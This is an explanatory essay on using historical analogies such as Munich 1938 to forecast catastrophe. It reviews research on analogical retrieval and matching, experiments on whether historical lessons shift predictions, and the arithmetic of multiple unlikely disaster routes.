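# Historical analogies as tools for forecasting catastrophe

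## What a historical analogy claims when it is used as a forecast

A historical analogy is an argument that because a past event and another event, often one still under way, are alike in some respects, they will probably be alike in others. People use such arguments to explain, persuade and decide, and also to forecast, especially when they fear a disaster for which they have no theory or statistics. Someone who says that the present feels like Europe in 1938 is making a forecast, though usually a vague one, and it takes some work to find out what the speaker is predicting.

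### The form of the inference

The psychologists Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, set out the predictive version in three lines, which amount to this:

- Situation X led to outcome Y.
- Today's situation resembles X.
- So today's situation will lead to something like Y.

In a historical analogy, the past event is the source case and the present one is the target case. A person recalls a source, matches its elements with elements of the target, and then infers that the target will share some further feature of the source that nobody has yet seen in the target. In a forecast, that feature is the outcome, which nobody can check because it has not happened. So even if everyone agrees about what happened in the past, the conclusion is only as good as the resemblance between the two cases.

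Some resemblances are much more useful for forecasting than others. Surface similarity is likeness in visible details such as names, places, types of leader or vocabulary, while structural similarity is likeness in the causal relations that produced the outcome. In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush warned an audience in Prague against dismissing the invasion as a quarrel in a faraway land. Inboden (2013), in *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience*, recounts that the audience recognised the phrase at once, because the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain had used it about Czechoslovakia in 1938. The city and the phrase are surface similarities, and they give no reason to expect any particular outcome. The structural question was whether getting away with taking Kuwait would make Iraq's ruler stronger or bolder,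 and so lead him to take more.

Even a nearly complete surface likeness can be worthless for prediction. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* (1980), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reproduces two share-price charts from a guide for investors, one supposedly illustrating resistance to a price rise and the other support for one. The charts are essentially identical until the sharp movements at their ends, so an investor who saw only the early part could not have known which ending to expect.

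### Four things to ask of an analogy

People look to a past crisis to learn at least four things about a possible disaster: how likely it is, when it will come, what shape it will take, and what anyone should do about it. Shape includes the disaster's cause, victims, speed, means and scale. Inboden, who classifies the ways American policymakers use history, makes a broader distinction between using the past to predict what will happen and using it to work out what can be done now. The finer division is useful because an analogy can be right about one of the four and wrong about another.

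Franklin Roosevelt's planning for the peace after the Second World War is an example. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May accused Roosevelt of being obsessed with avoiding the mistakes Woodrow Wilson had made after the First. Francis Gavin's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021) summarises the charge as Roosevelt overrating the danger of a German and Japanese revival and underrating the risk of Soviet belligerence. The comparison with 1919 was a good forecast that victory would not settle matters and that a new great-power conflict would threaten the peace. It was wrong about the shape of that conflict, since it directed attention to the wrong countries. It was also a poor guide to timing, because two decades separated the world wars, while the Cold War began within a few years.

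Wilson was a Virginian who thought the North had treated the defeated South too harshly after the American Civil War, and Inboden traces his wish for milder terms for Germany partly to that belief. Inboden calls this kind of reasoning "error avoidance" and separates it from analogical prediction. A leader who reasons this way claims only that a particular action failed before and will fail again. The leader need not believe that the two situations match, or know what will happen next.

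Advice can also turn out well when the comparison behind it is poor. In July 1950 President Harry Truman, urging Congress to send troops to South Korea, invoked what he called "the fateful lesson of the 1930's", that aggression must be met firmly. May's 1973 book treats this as a blunder in reasoning, because Truman and his advisers relied on a supposed historical maxim to discard their own earlier calculations and go to war for territory that had been outside America's declared interests only months before. According to The New York Review of Books, May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt supported Truman's initial decision in *Thinking in Time* (1986) but still faulted the analogies that had led him to it. If they were right, the fact that the decision was sensible is weak evidence for the comparison with the 1930s.

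### Europe in 1938 and 1939

The events behind the most familiar of these comparisons took eighteen months. On March 11–13, 1938, Nazi Germany annexed Austria, its first act of territorial expansion, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Territorial Aggression*. On September 29–30, the leaders of Britain, France, Italy and Germany met in Munich and agreed that Germany could annex the Sudetenland, a region of Czechoslovakia with a German majority, in return for a pledge of peace from Hitler. Czechoslovakia had no part in the talks. It gave way under heavy British and French pressure, according to the museum's *German Prewar Expansion*. Hitler broke the agreement on March 15, 1939, when German forces occupied Bohemia and Moravia, including Prague. About a week later they took Memel from Lithuania. That spring Hitler demanded the Free City of Danzig and a German-controlled route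 across Poland to East Prussia, which was cut off from the rest of Germany. According to the timeline in SparkNotes' *Germany Under Hitler*, Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union on August 23 and invaded Poland on September 1, and Britain and France declared war on September 3.

People draw two different things from this story. One is the policy lesson that concessions to an aggressor invite further aggression. Truman applied it in 1950, and so did Bush, who asked in a letter to his children on the last day of 1990 how many lives using force earlier might have saved. The lesson yields advice and a conditional forecast that if we give way, we should expect more demands and eventually war. It can't help us judge whether a disaster is coming when nobody is demanding anything.

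The other use describes a mood. The speaker invokes what they believe people felt in 1938 and 1939, a sense that something terrible was coming, without a clear idea of what. (What people at the time did expect is a matter of record and needs to be checked separately.) A speaker who uses the analogy this way is claiming that a catastrophe is likely, and perhaps near, without saying what form it will take or what should be done about it.

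The two uses need different evidence. The policy lesson requires showing that the concession at Munich helped to cause what followed, and that the same mechanism is at work in the target case. This is difficult because the outbreak of the war supports more than one lesson. Some people blame the appeasement of 1938, while others blame the harsh terms imposed on Germany in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, which would suggest treating a resentful power more gently. Ghilani and colleagues built experiments on these two lessons, applied to American policy toward Iran.

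The dread people felt in 1938 did not cause the invasion of Poland, so a similar mood today can only be a sign of disaster, as a falling barometer is a sign of a storm. Such a sign is informative only if it appears more often before disasters than at other times. This is hard to judge from memory, because the autumns when people felt the same dread and nothing happened are much harder to remember than 1938. Someone who accepts the policy lesson therefore has no particular reason to trust the mood, or vice versa.

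### One case, many cases, or a mechanism

A single analogy is one of three common ways to get from the past to a forecast. Another is to collect a reference class, a set of past cases chosen by a stated rule, and find its base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Fischhoff has a small table of invented counts that makes the difference plain. He attaches no events to the numbers, so the labels here are stand-ins:

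| | Concession | No concession |
|---|---|---|
| War followed | 36 | 8 |
| No war followed | 5 | 23 |

In this imaginary history, war followed 36 of 41 concessions (88 percent) and 8 of 31 refusals (26 percent), so a concession would be a real warning sign. If all four cells held 36 instead, war would follow half the concessions and half the refusals, and knowing that a government had conceded would not help a forecaster predict war. Someone arguing that concessions lead to war would still have 36 examples to cite. Munich belongs in the top left cell, with the other concessions that were followed by war, and a person who argues from Munich alone has looked at one entry in that cell and none in the other three. Fischhoff reports that when people without statistical training judge whether two things go together, they similarly attend to the cases in which both occurred.

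Base rates also have a weakness, because they depend on the rule for counting cases. To calculate how often war follows a concession, a forecaster must decide what counts as a concession, how soon the war must follow, and how far back the records should go. Each decision changes the number, and there may be no neutral way to choose.

The remaining approach is a causal model, an account of which conditions produce the outcome and how the outcome would change if one of them changed. A model of the road to war in 1939 might include German rearmament, Hitler's aims and the chances of an alliance against him. Such a model can apply to a situation with no close precedent, but it can also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect, even if it has predicted well. Fischhoff gives the example of a formula that predicts a racehorse's speed from its past wins, its jockey's past wins and the weight it carries.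 If winning horses attract winning jockeys, the first two factors overlap, and the formula does not show how much each contributes, even if it helps a gambler somewhat. Causes are even harder to identify from a single case. Fischhoff compares a theory fitted too closely to its evidence to a suit cut so exactly for one man in one pose that it will not fit him when he breathes out. An explanation that accounts for every turn of 1938 and 1939 may likewise fail to fit any other crisis.

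*Deciding How to Decide* (2015), an article on choosing decision-making tools, argues that the choice should depend partly on how well people understand the variables that determine success, and that methods drawing on several analogies at once should be used more widely. Several analogies may still not settle a disagreement when people have no shared rule for deciding which cases count, as in the American debate over Vietnam in 1964–65. Inboden relates that President Lyndon Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Rusk looked to Korea and Munich and saw a need to resist, while Under Secretary of State George Ball looked to Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had beaten the French in 1954, and expected a Western army to lose again.

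One way to compare forecasting methods is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who put the chance of war at 70 percent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if war comes and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Nobody can score the statement that the present is like 1938 until its author adds a probability, a date and a description of what would count as the predicted event.

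### Why people rely on the past, and how badly

Fischhoff defends the use of history by asking, "Where else could one turn for wisdom and accumulated experience?" The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) makes the same point, calling the past "the only data we have" on lasting patterns of human behaviour. Base rates and the evidence for causal models both come from past cases, so a forecaster who refuses to use analogies is still using history.

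May wrote that policymakers "ordinarily use history badly" because they seize on a recent event, usually the last war, and project it forward in a straight line. Gavin adds that the past is large enough to support almost any view. Someone worried about appeasing a rising authoritarian state can cite the 1930s, and someone worried about American overreach can cite Vietnam. Neustadt and May wrote *Thinking in Time* partly as a remedy. They advised officials to separate what is known about a situation from what is unclear and what they presume, and then to write down how it differs from the past case as well as how it is similar. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* similarly argues that policymakers would be worse off without lessons from history and that historians should help them use those lessons more precisely.

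How common the misuse is remains less certain than May's "ordinarily" suggests, because he supported the claim with a handful of American decisions, several of them notorious. Fischhoff warns that dwelling on failures makes failure seem more common than it was, and the warning also applies to studies of bad analogies. Critics are also subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome, once known, as having been more foreseeable than it was. This bias makes Chamberlain look more foolish, and Truman's or Johnson's advisers more careless, than the evidence they had at the time would justify. Inboden objects that scholars often blame a false analogy for a bad policy when the leader was not using history to predict anything.

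In 1973 May himself predicted "with highest confidence" that the coming decade would not bring another round of the Cold War, a forecast that Gavin considers badly wrong. If "highest confidence" meant 95 percent, May gave a new round a 5 percent chance, and his Brier score was (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. But one wrong forecast is little evidence about his method. Judging the method would require many forecasts with stated probabilities, including those forgotten because they came true.

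## How a past crisis comes to mind and changes what people expect

The first three steps of reasoning by analogy are retrieving a source case, matching it with the target case and inferring something new. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, list a fourth, checking the inference against what the reasoner already knows about the target. People can make a mistake at one step and still complete the next easily. For example, they can find a close match for a badly chosen source, and the close match may reassure them that they chose well.

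### Retrieval

In 1980 the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak ran the standard experiment on retrieval, which Holyoak describes in *Analogy*, a review of the field. They had college students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. His whole army can't pass safely along any single road, so he sends small groups down several roads and they arrive together. A few minutes later, the students tried to work out how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour, when rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

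About 10 percent of students who had not read the story found this solution, and only about 20 percent of those who had read it did. When the experimenters then mentioned that one of the earlier stories might help, about 75 percent succeeded. So most of the students could use the story, but it hadn't occurred to them until the hint.

In 1987 the psychologist Mark Keane showed that people are more likely to recall a story when its subject resembles the problem in front of them. His participants studied a story one to three days before they saw the tumour problem. Of those who had read about a surgeon treating a brain tumour, 88 percent thought of the story, compared with 12 percent of those who had read about the general. Once Keane pointed the story out, about 86 percent reached the solution whichever version they had studied, so the surgeon story came to mind more easily but was no better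 as a guide to the answer.

Many later experiments, with both adults and children, found the same gap. Holyoak summarizes the findings as showing that retrieval depends more on surface similarity and matching more on structural similarity. Both are only tendencies, and structure can affect retrieval too. In experiments by Charles Wharton and colleagues in the 1990s, students read about a dozen stories, including one about a person who fails to get into an Ivy League college and then decides the goal was never worth having. Later they read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. One new story was a fairy tale with the same plot, about a unicorn that tries to cross a river and has to turn back. Another used similar material, but the character's failure led to self-doubt. When students had studied only one related story, both new stories brought it to mind about equally often.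 When they had studied two competing stories, they recalled the one with the matching plot more often, even a week later.

Holyoak thinks ordinary memory is more like the second situation, since most events resemble several things we remember. If so, the fortress experiment makes people look somewhat worse at retrieval than they are. People also find structurally similar cases more readily when they come up with their own examples than when they try to recall cases an experimenter gave them earlier. Still, the bias is a serious problem for forecasting. Someone watching a dictator mass troops on a border will easily think of Hitler. Nothing in the news will remind them of a dispute from another century and continent, even if it had the same causes and ended quietly.

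### Why leaders reach for the last war

Political scientists reached a similar view of leaders by reading archives. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that decision makers see the world through their personal and generational histories, according to a summary in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study aid. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which quotes Jervis's line "I'll see it when I believe it", argues that people take their sense of how world politics works from the formative experience of their early adulthood and from the most recent event that seems comparable. People try to force each new problem into one of these two experiences, which are a very small sample of history.

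George H. W. Bush, who compared Kuwait with Czechoslovakia, had flown for the US Navy in the Second World War. His case fits Jervis's account but is weak evidence for it, because younger people with no memory of the war made the same comparison.

Hornstein's *Afghanistanization* (2021) examines how the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam, and names two mental shortcuts that probably contributed to the comparison. One is availability, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind easily, which favours recent, dramatic or personally experienced events. The other is representativeness, which here means choosing a past case because it looks like the present one, as Keane's participants did with the surgeon. Hornstein takes the second idea from the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, who found that policymakers choose analogies by their superficial similarity to the current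 situation.

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) uses the American decisions of 1965 on Vietnam to argue that leaders use analogies to process information as well as to justify policies. Many historians suspect instead that officials decide first and look for a precedent afterwards. As Ghilani and colleagues summarise Khong's argument, an analogy helps a leader define the situation and its stakes, then assess the available courses of action and predict their consequences. Khong expects leaders to rely on analogies most when a situation is new, uncertain and ambiguous.

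Sincere and convenient analogies can sound identical in a speech, so it is hard to tell reasoning from justification. One approach is to look for cases in which different analogies imply different choices. Munich and Korea, the two analogies that Johnson and Rusk favoured in 1965, were both reasons to resist, but only Korea was also a reason for restraint. China had entered that war in late 1950 as American-led forces neared its border. Johnson sent ground troops to South Vietnam and never invaded the North, which fits reasoning from Korea better than reasoning from Munich. But officials could also have feared China without any analogy, so the pattern supports Khong's view without proving it.

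Ghilani and colleagues cite polling research that found a correlation between Americans' support for military intervention and their preference for the Second World War over Vietnam as a comparison. The analogy may have produced the attitude, or people who already favoured intervention may have chosen the comparison that supported their view.

### Matching, and the two Gulf Wars in students' heads

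When a politician or a newspaper supplies the past case, the audience doesn't have to recall one. In January 1991, Americans did not have to think of the Second World War unaided. They only had to work out who in the current crisis corresponded to whom in that war.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the most influential account of how people match one case to another. Under her structure-mapping theory, people match the relations between objects, and the objects need not look alike. Electrons in a circuit don't resemble commuters in a subway tunnel, but adding a resistor reduces the flow of electricity just as a narrow gate reduces the flow of people. Gentner proposed that people prefer matches in which a higher-order relation, such as cause, connects many other relations. This is why structural similarity matters more once a person has two cases side by side.

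Matching things by their roles rather than their looks takes mental effort, and people do it less under strain. Arthur Markman and Gentner showed people two pictures and asked which object in the second went with a given object in the first. Holyoak illustrates the task with a man who fails to restrain a dog in one picture and a tree that fails to restrain a dog in the other. People who have to match only the man often pick a boy, because a boy looks like a man. People who have to match three objects at once are more likely to notice the roles and pick the tree. In other experiments, students chose lookalikes more often when they had to generate random digits while matching, or when hurried arithmetic had made them anxious. Matching pictures is very different from judging whether war is coming, but frightened people are probably no better than calm ones at making that judgment.

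Spellman and Holyoak studied matching during an actual war. On January 17 and 18, 1991, the two days after the American-led attack on Iraq began, they asked psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein was analogous to Hitler, whether or not they agreed. The students then wrote down the most natural Second World War match for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush. Of the 122 who attempted the task, 42 gave answers complete and conventional enough for the main analysis. They divided as follows:

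| | United States matched with itself | United States matched with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush matched with Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched with Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Thirty-four of the 42 (81 percent) matched Bush and the United States to a wartime leader and that leader's own country. Twenty-one chose Roosevelt and the United States, and 13 chose Churchill and Britain. The other eight paired a leader with the other country, six in one combination and two in the other. Both common answers make sense. The United States is most like itself, but it entered the war in 1941 only after Japan had bombed it. Bush, by contrast, had led the opposition to Saddam from early on, as Churchill had with Hitler.

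The match students chose for the United States also affected their other matches. Among students who matched the United States with itself, 8 of the 16 who found a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. Among those who had already matched the United States with Britain, none of 7 did, and most chose France. Spellman and Holyoak compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways, with all the corners switching together when the view changes.

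Spellman and Holyoak explained the pattern with a computer model called ACME, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine. For a follow-up experiment, they described each war in simple statements, 76 for the Gulf War and more than a hundred for each version of the Second World War. The program creates a unit for every possible match, such as Kuwait with Poland, and connects the units so that compatible matches strengthen each other and incompatible ones weaken each other. If "Iraq attacked Kuwait" corresponds to "Germany attacked Poland", the matches of Iraq with Germany and Kuwait with Poland gain support, while the match of Kuwait with Austria loses it. The program adjusts the levels of support until they stop changing, which took between 323 and 397 rounds. Each match it settled on was the students' most common or second most common answer. This is a decent fit, though Spellman and Holyoak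 wrote the statements by hand and describe them as only a rough approximation of what the students knew.

The researchers also gave the program a fixed bias toward matching Saddam with Hitler, because they had told the students to assume that match, and the other matches had to fit around it. Something similar happens when a speaker persuades an audience to accept a single match. Holyoak argues that once Americans had accepted Saddam as Hitler, they saw Kuwait as the first victim, Saudi Arabia as the next and the United States as the defender, and paid less attention to awkward facts such as Kuwait's lack of democracy.

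In the follow-up, which ran from February 13 to March 15, 1991, 76 other students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but emphasising different people and countries. One emphasised Roosevelt and the United States, and another Churchill and Britain. Of the 25 students who read one of these two and kept leader and country together in their answers, 22 gave the pair their history had emphasised. The other two histories emphasised one country's leader and the other country, but students who read them did not reliably repeat the mismatch. They mostly chose the emphasised leader and matched the country to him. Across all four versions, 44 of the 50 students with usable answers kept leader and country together.

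Spellman and Holyoak asked students for matches, not predictions, but the matches would lead to different forecasts if students simply carried over what happened to each country. A student who matched Saudi Arabia to Britain would expect it to suffer bombing and hold out, while one who matched it to France would expect an invader to overrun it within weeks. The match for Kuwait would affect the expected timing. Of the 122 students, 12 gave two or three matches for Kuwait, most often Poland and Austria. The wider war began within days of the attack on Poland, but nearly eighteen months after the annexation of Austria. Two people could therefore agree completely that Saddam was another Hitler, know the same history and still expect different things.

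Agreement on an analogy is therefore a poor sign of agreement on a forecast. Coherence is also a poor sign of accuracy, since both sets of roles were coherent and a few paragraphs of true but selective history were enough to tip students toward one of them. The two patterns also describe only the best-informed third of the class. Of the 122 students, 41 gave no match for Bush, the United States or both, and 15 failed to match Iraq with Germany even though the instructions all but told them to.

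People's purposes also affect which cases they match. In a later experiment by the same researchers, students read about imaginary countries on two planets. One country, Barebrute, was poor but had a strong army. Students whose task had led them to think about economics tended to match it with a poor country on the other planet, while those led to think about military power tended to match it with a strong one, although the stories supported both matches equally. A finance minister and a general could presumably match the same real crisis to different past ones in this way.

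### From a match to an expectation

After matching a past crisis to a present one, people use the past crisis to fill in what they don't know about the present one. Holyoak and colleagues call the basic procedure "copy with substitution and generation". The reasoner takes something that was true of the past crisis, replaces each element with its counterpart in the present one, and makes up a counterpart if there isn't one. For example, someone reasoning from 1939 turns "Hitler broke the Munich agreement and took Prague" into "this leader will break this agreement and take that capital", and can supply a capital if none obviously corresponds to Prague.

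If nothing limited which facts people carried over from a past crisis, every fact about 1939 without a known match in the present would become a prediction. In 1996 Mary Lassaline tested two possible limits by giving students descriptions of imaginary animals and asking how probable various conclusions were. Students rated a conclusion as more probable when the two animals shared more attributes and when the description linked the attributes. In one example, the first animal had a weak immune system and a keen sense of smell, and the second also had a keen sense of smell. Students were more willing to conclude that the second animal had a weak immune system if they had read that one attribute "develops before" the other, and more willing still if they had read that one "causes" the other.

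The second limit is sensible, but it depends on the causal claim people have read, whether or not that claim is true. The first limit is more worrying because, if shared attributes raise confidence by themselves, a speaker can make a catastrophe seem more likely by adding resemblances unrelated to its causes.

People also tend to attach crude causal claims to famous events. In *History, Learning, and International Relations*, Lebow and Zhang criticize political lessons for ignoring context and treating outcomes as determined. The Munich lesson allows only appeasement or resistance, though a government might combine them, or combine either with something else. Someone who applies this version of Munich to a new crisis makes a confident prediction because that version leaves out the details that made 1938 uncertain.

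People also seem more likely to draw inferences from a single case when they have no clear rule to apply, as happens in many crises. In experiments that the psychologist Stephen Read published in 1983 and 1984, people predicted one person's behaviour from that of a single other person when the two matched on features that seemed causally relevant, but they tended to do so only when they had no clear rule.

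### Checking, and a resemblance that nobody noticed

The last step should catch errors made in the earlier ones. Leaders do sometimes limit an analogy in this way, or at least act as though they had. Holyoak observes that Bush considered Saddam enough like Hitler to justify driving him out of Kuwait in 1991, but not enough to justify removing him from power. This step can also fail, because people can't check an analogy if they don't know they are using one. Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) is the classic demonstration.

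In the first two of Gilovich's three experiments, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, who all assessed athletes for a living, rated the prospects of imaginary college players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional who played the same position.

In Gilovich's third experiment, 42 political science undergraduates read about an imaginary international crisis and recommended how to resolve it. The description included incidental details that evoked either the Second World War or Vietnam but had no bearing on what a government should do. In American debates, people draw opposite lessons from the two wars, and the students' recommendations shifted depending on which war the details evoked.

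The students did so even though they did not see the crisis and the past war as alike, a finding that Ghilani and colleagues emphasise. Later experimenters found that an analogy could also change what people remembered about a current issue, such as gay rights, without their noticing a similarity between the two. These results don't fit well with the idea that people recall Munich, compare it with the present, find a good match and draw a conclusion. It seems more likely that a past case can make some responses feel natural without an explicit comparison. If so, warning people against bad analogies would not help much.

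The foreign policy experiment divided only 42 students among several versions of a story, and samples that small often exaggerate an effect. The students were also giving advice about an invented crisis, and advice can change while expectations stay the same. A reminder of the Second World War, for example, might make inaction seem shameful without making war seem any more likely.

### Four tests of whether predictions move

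Ghilani and colleagues studied expectations specifically, using real events that were still unfolding. They ran four experiments between 2015 and the aftermath of the October 2017 Catalan referendum, and preregistered all but the first. These are the most direct tests of whether a historical lesson changes a forecast, and the results are much less striking than Gilovich's.

The first two experiments concerned the agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme. Participants read a short text blaming the Second World War either on the harsh Treaty of Versailles or on appeasement at Munich. Then, in what was presented as a separate study, they read an invented newspaper article describing the American stance toward Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. They divided 100 percent among three things Iran might do within five years: use nuclear energy for civilian purposes, use it for military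 purposes, or give up its nuclear programme. The researchers subtracted the military figure from the civilian one, giving a score from −100 to 100. If the lessons worked as analogies, people who had read about Munich should have been more pessimistic when the American stance was conciliatory, and people who had read about Versailles more pessimistic when it was uncompromising.

The 132 participants in Study 1, mostly Belgian psychology students, took part in March 2015 while negotiations were still going on. Their average scores leaned in the predicted direction. After the Versailles text, the average was 7.7 for a conciliatory stance and −12.1 for an uncompromising one. After the Munich text, the averages were −11.8 and −8.1, respectively. But individual answers varied so much that a pattern this strong would turn up by chance about 13 percent of the time. The researchers then looked for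 subgroups and found the effect among participants who said they knew little about the news and about Iran. Those who reported knowing more seemed to ignore the lesson.

Looking for subgroups after a disappointing result can easily turn up false patterns, so Study 2 repeated the experiment with 392 British adults in August 2016, when the deal was in force. This time the lesson had no overall effect. Whichever one they had read, people expected a slightly better outcome from a conciliatory stance, by between six and seven points. The difference between better and less informed participants did reappear (p = .014), and Ghilani and colleagues treat this as a replication. But the effect among the less informed was weak and could easily have been chance (p = .108). Much of the difference came from better informed people, whose answers leaned against the lesson.

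Study 3 used different events. Its 361 participants, mostly Belgian and French, read about Italy's part in the military campaign against the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held territory in Iraq and Syria, and said how well they expected it to go. They then read an article about Operation Infinite Reach, the American airstrikes of 1998 on al-Qaeda targets in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan. The article ended with one of two invented findings, that the strikes had provoked the attacks of September 11, 2001, or that they had prevented something worse. Participants then estimated the chances that the Italian campaign would succeed, fail or have no effect within two years, dividing 100 percent among the three outcomes. Ghilani and colleagues report that participants who had read that the 1998 strikes backfired were more pessimistic about the campaign, a difference that chance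 alone would rarely produce (p = .006). The two groups did not differ in their expectations of a terrorist attack in Italy.

The paper's figures for this result conflict. Its text gives average scores, adjusted for what participants had expected beforehand, of −9.59 for the group who read that the strikes had backfired and −5.30 for the group who read that the strikes had prevented something worse. The table of raw averages reverses the order, with −4.89 for the first group and −13.07 for the second. In the raw averages, then, the people who read about a failure were more optimistic.

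Adjusting for earlier expectations can't easily explain this. The two groups began almost level, at 3.20 and 3.3 on a seven-point scale. A rough calculation suggests that this difference would move the gap by about one point, but reversing the gap would take more than twelve. The published significance level also fits the eight-point gap in the table better than the four-point gap in the text. Someone may have swapped the labels of the table's two columns, in which case the conclusion stands, or the effect may have run the other way. The data are online, so it should be possible to find out, but until someone does, it would be unwise to rely on Study 3.

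In Study 4, 397 participants, mostly Belgian students, considered what would follow Catalonia's referendum on independence from Spain. They read that Kosovo's 1991 referendum had been either the main trigger of the later violence or only a minor factor. Neither the version they read nor their knowledge of Catalonia, which the researchers this time also measured with true-or-false questions, made a detectable difference. Ghilani and colleagues consider the study inconclusive. Both versions presented the referendum as contributing to the war, so both may have made people more pessimistic by a similar amount.

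The researchers then combined the four. The figures below are correlations, where zero means no effect and a negative number means predictions moved the way the lesson implied. "Less informed" and "better informed" refer to people one standard deviation below and above average in knowledge.

| | Participants | Everyone | Less informed | Better informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (Iran) | 132 | −.13 | −.32 | .02 |
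| Study 2 (Iran) | 392 | .00 | −.11 | .14 |
| Study 3 (Islamic State) | 361 | −.14 | −.22 | −.05 |
| Study 4 (Catalonia) | 397 | .02 | .04 | .00 |
| Combined | 1,282 | −.04 | −.12 | .03 |

Psychologists often express such effects as d, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. The combined effect for all participants is d = −.08, which is close to zero and could be due to chance. For less informed participants it is −.24, which is usually considered small. The standard deviation in the Iran studies was around 40 points, so an effect of that size would be about ten points, equivalent to a participant moving five percentage points from a peaceful outcome to a military one.

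Even the −.24 is less certain than it looks. The researchers first noticed the role of knowledge in Study 1, which is included in the average. When they used a method that allows the true effect to vary between situations, the range of plausible values just included zero. The result also depends heavily on Study 3. If the studies are weighted by size, leaving out Study 3 weakens the figure for less informed people to about −.15. If the raw averages are right and Study 3's sign should be reversed, the effect disappears.

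Reading a brief lesson about the past seems to barely change the forecasts of well-informed people, and may slightly change those of less informed people. That effect is weaker than the importance politicians attach to these comparisons would suggest. But the texts were short, and the experimenters deliberately left participants to make the connection themselves. A president who names Munich on television and explains the parallel is making a stronger appeal, and how such appeals persuade the public is a separate question. Ghilani and colleagues also chose events that did not directly involve their participants' own countries, and people who feel threatened may respond differently.

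Participants in Study 3 who thought the comparison with 1998 was sound were no more affected by the lesson than those who did not think it was. This agrees with Gilovich's finding that a resemblance can influence people who don't accept it. But the lesson's effect is itself doubtful, so this result is weak evidence about what strengthens it.

None of these experiments were designed to test whether analogies made forecasts more accurate. Gilovich's crisis was imaginary and had no outcome. Ghilani and colleagues collected percentages that could in principle be scored against events, but the scores would reveal little about the value of historical lessons, because participants were randomly assigned opposing lessons and then asked about a single situation. Whichever lesson happened to point toward the eventual outcome would seem to have helped. The Islamic State lost nearly all its territory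 within about two years of Study 3, so scoring would favour participants who had become more hopeful for whatever reason. The Iran forecasts are harder still to score, because the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018, which neither Munich nor Versailles would have led anyone to expect.

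## How a comparison conveys danger without saying what form it will take

Participants in the experiments on Iran and Catalonia knew which outcomes they had to consider, whereas a person who says that the present feels like 1939 often has no specific outcome in mind. Such a person believes that something terrible is fairly likely, but if a listener asks what it will be, they can only give examples, and they may think each one unlikely.

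### Five unlikely routes

Suppose a speaker can think of five ways in which a catastrophe could happen within ten years, and gives each a 4 percent chance. If the five are independent, meaning that one of them happening makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance of escaping all five is 0.96 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.815. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.185, or 18.5 percent.

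A listener who examines the stories one at a time will reasonably find each of them hard to believe, since the odds against each are 24 to 1. But the listener would be wrong to conclude from this that a catastrophe of any kind is unlikely.

The 18.5 percent figure holds only if the five routes are independent. If no two could both happen, the total would be 20 percent. If all five had a single cause, so that they happened together or not at all, it would be 4 percent. For real dangers the total is probably somewhere in between, since a breakdown in relations between two governments would make a blockade, a cyberattack and a nuclear accident all more likely.

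The same arithmetic can make almost any worry look serious. Someone can imagine 100 independent disasters, give each a 1 percent chance, and get a 63 percent chance that at least one will happen. If the right figure for each were 0.01 percent, the total would be about 1 percent, and it is very hard to know which figure is right for a made-up story. So the arithmetic is a good reply to someone who rejects the danger because every route is improbable, but it can't establish that the danger is large.

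### What people do with possibilities nobody has named

The speaker may also have missed the way the catastrophe will actually happen. A list of five dangers therefore needs a sixth entry for "something else", and people tend to give such entries much too little weight.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with an experiment described in *Facts vs. Facts vs. Fears* (1980), using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram, which engineers call a fault tree, had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Those who saw the full diagram put 7.8 percent under "other". Two more groups saw diagrams that left out three of the named branches. Those problems now belonged under "other", so its share should have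 risen to match. The researchers later gave the full diagram and one of the short ones to professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average.

| | Share put under "other" | Share that would match the full diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Students, starting, ignition and mischief missing | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, battery, fuel and engine missing | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, starting, ignition and mischief missing | 21.5% | 44.1% |

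Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics gave "other" about half of what they should have, while students with the same diagram gave it less than a third. But the mechanics knew that ignition systems fail, and they didn't use most of that knowledge when the diagram didn't mention them. In a second study, people who saw a short diagram also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all. This is a problem for anyone warning of an unfamiliar disaster, since most of what they fear may belong under "other".

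The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. A person compares the evidence that comes to mind for a description, which the theory calls its support, with the support for the alternative:

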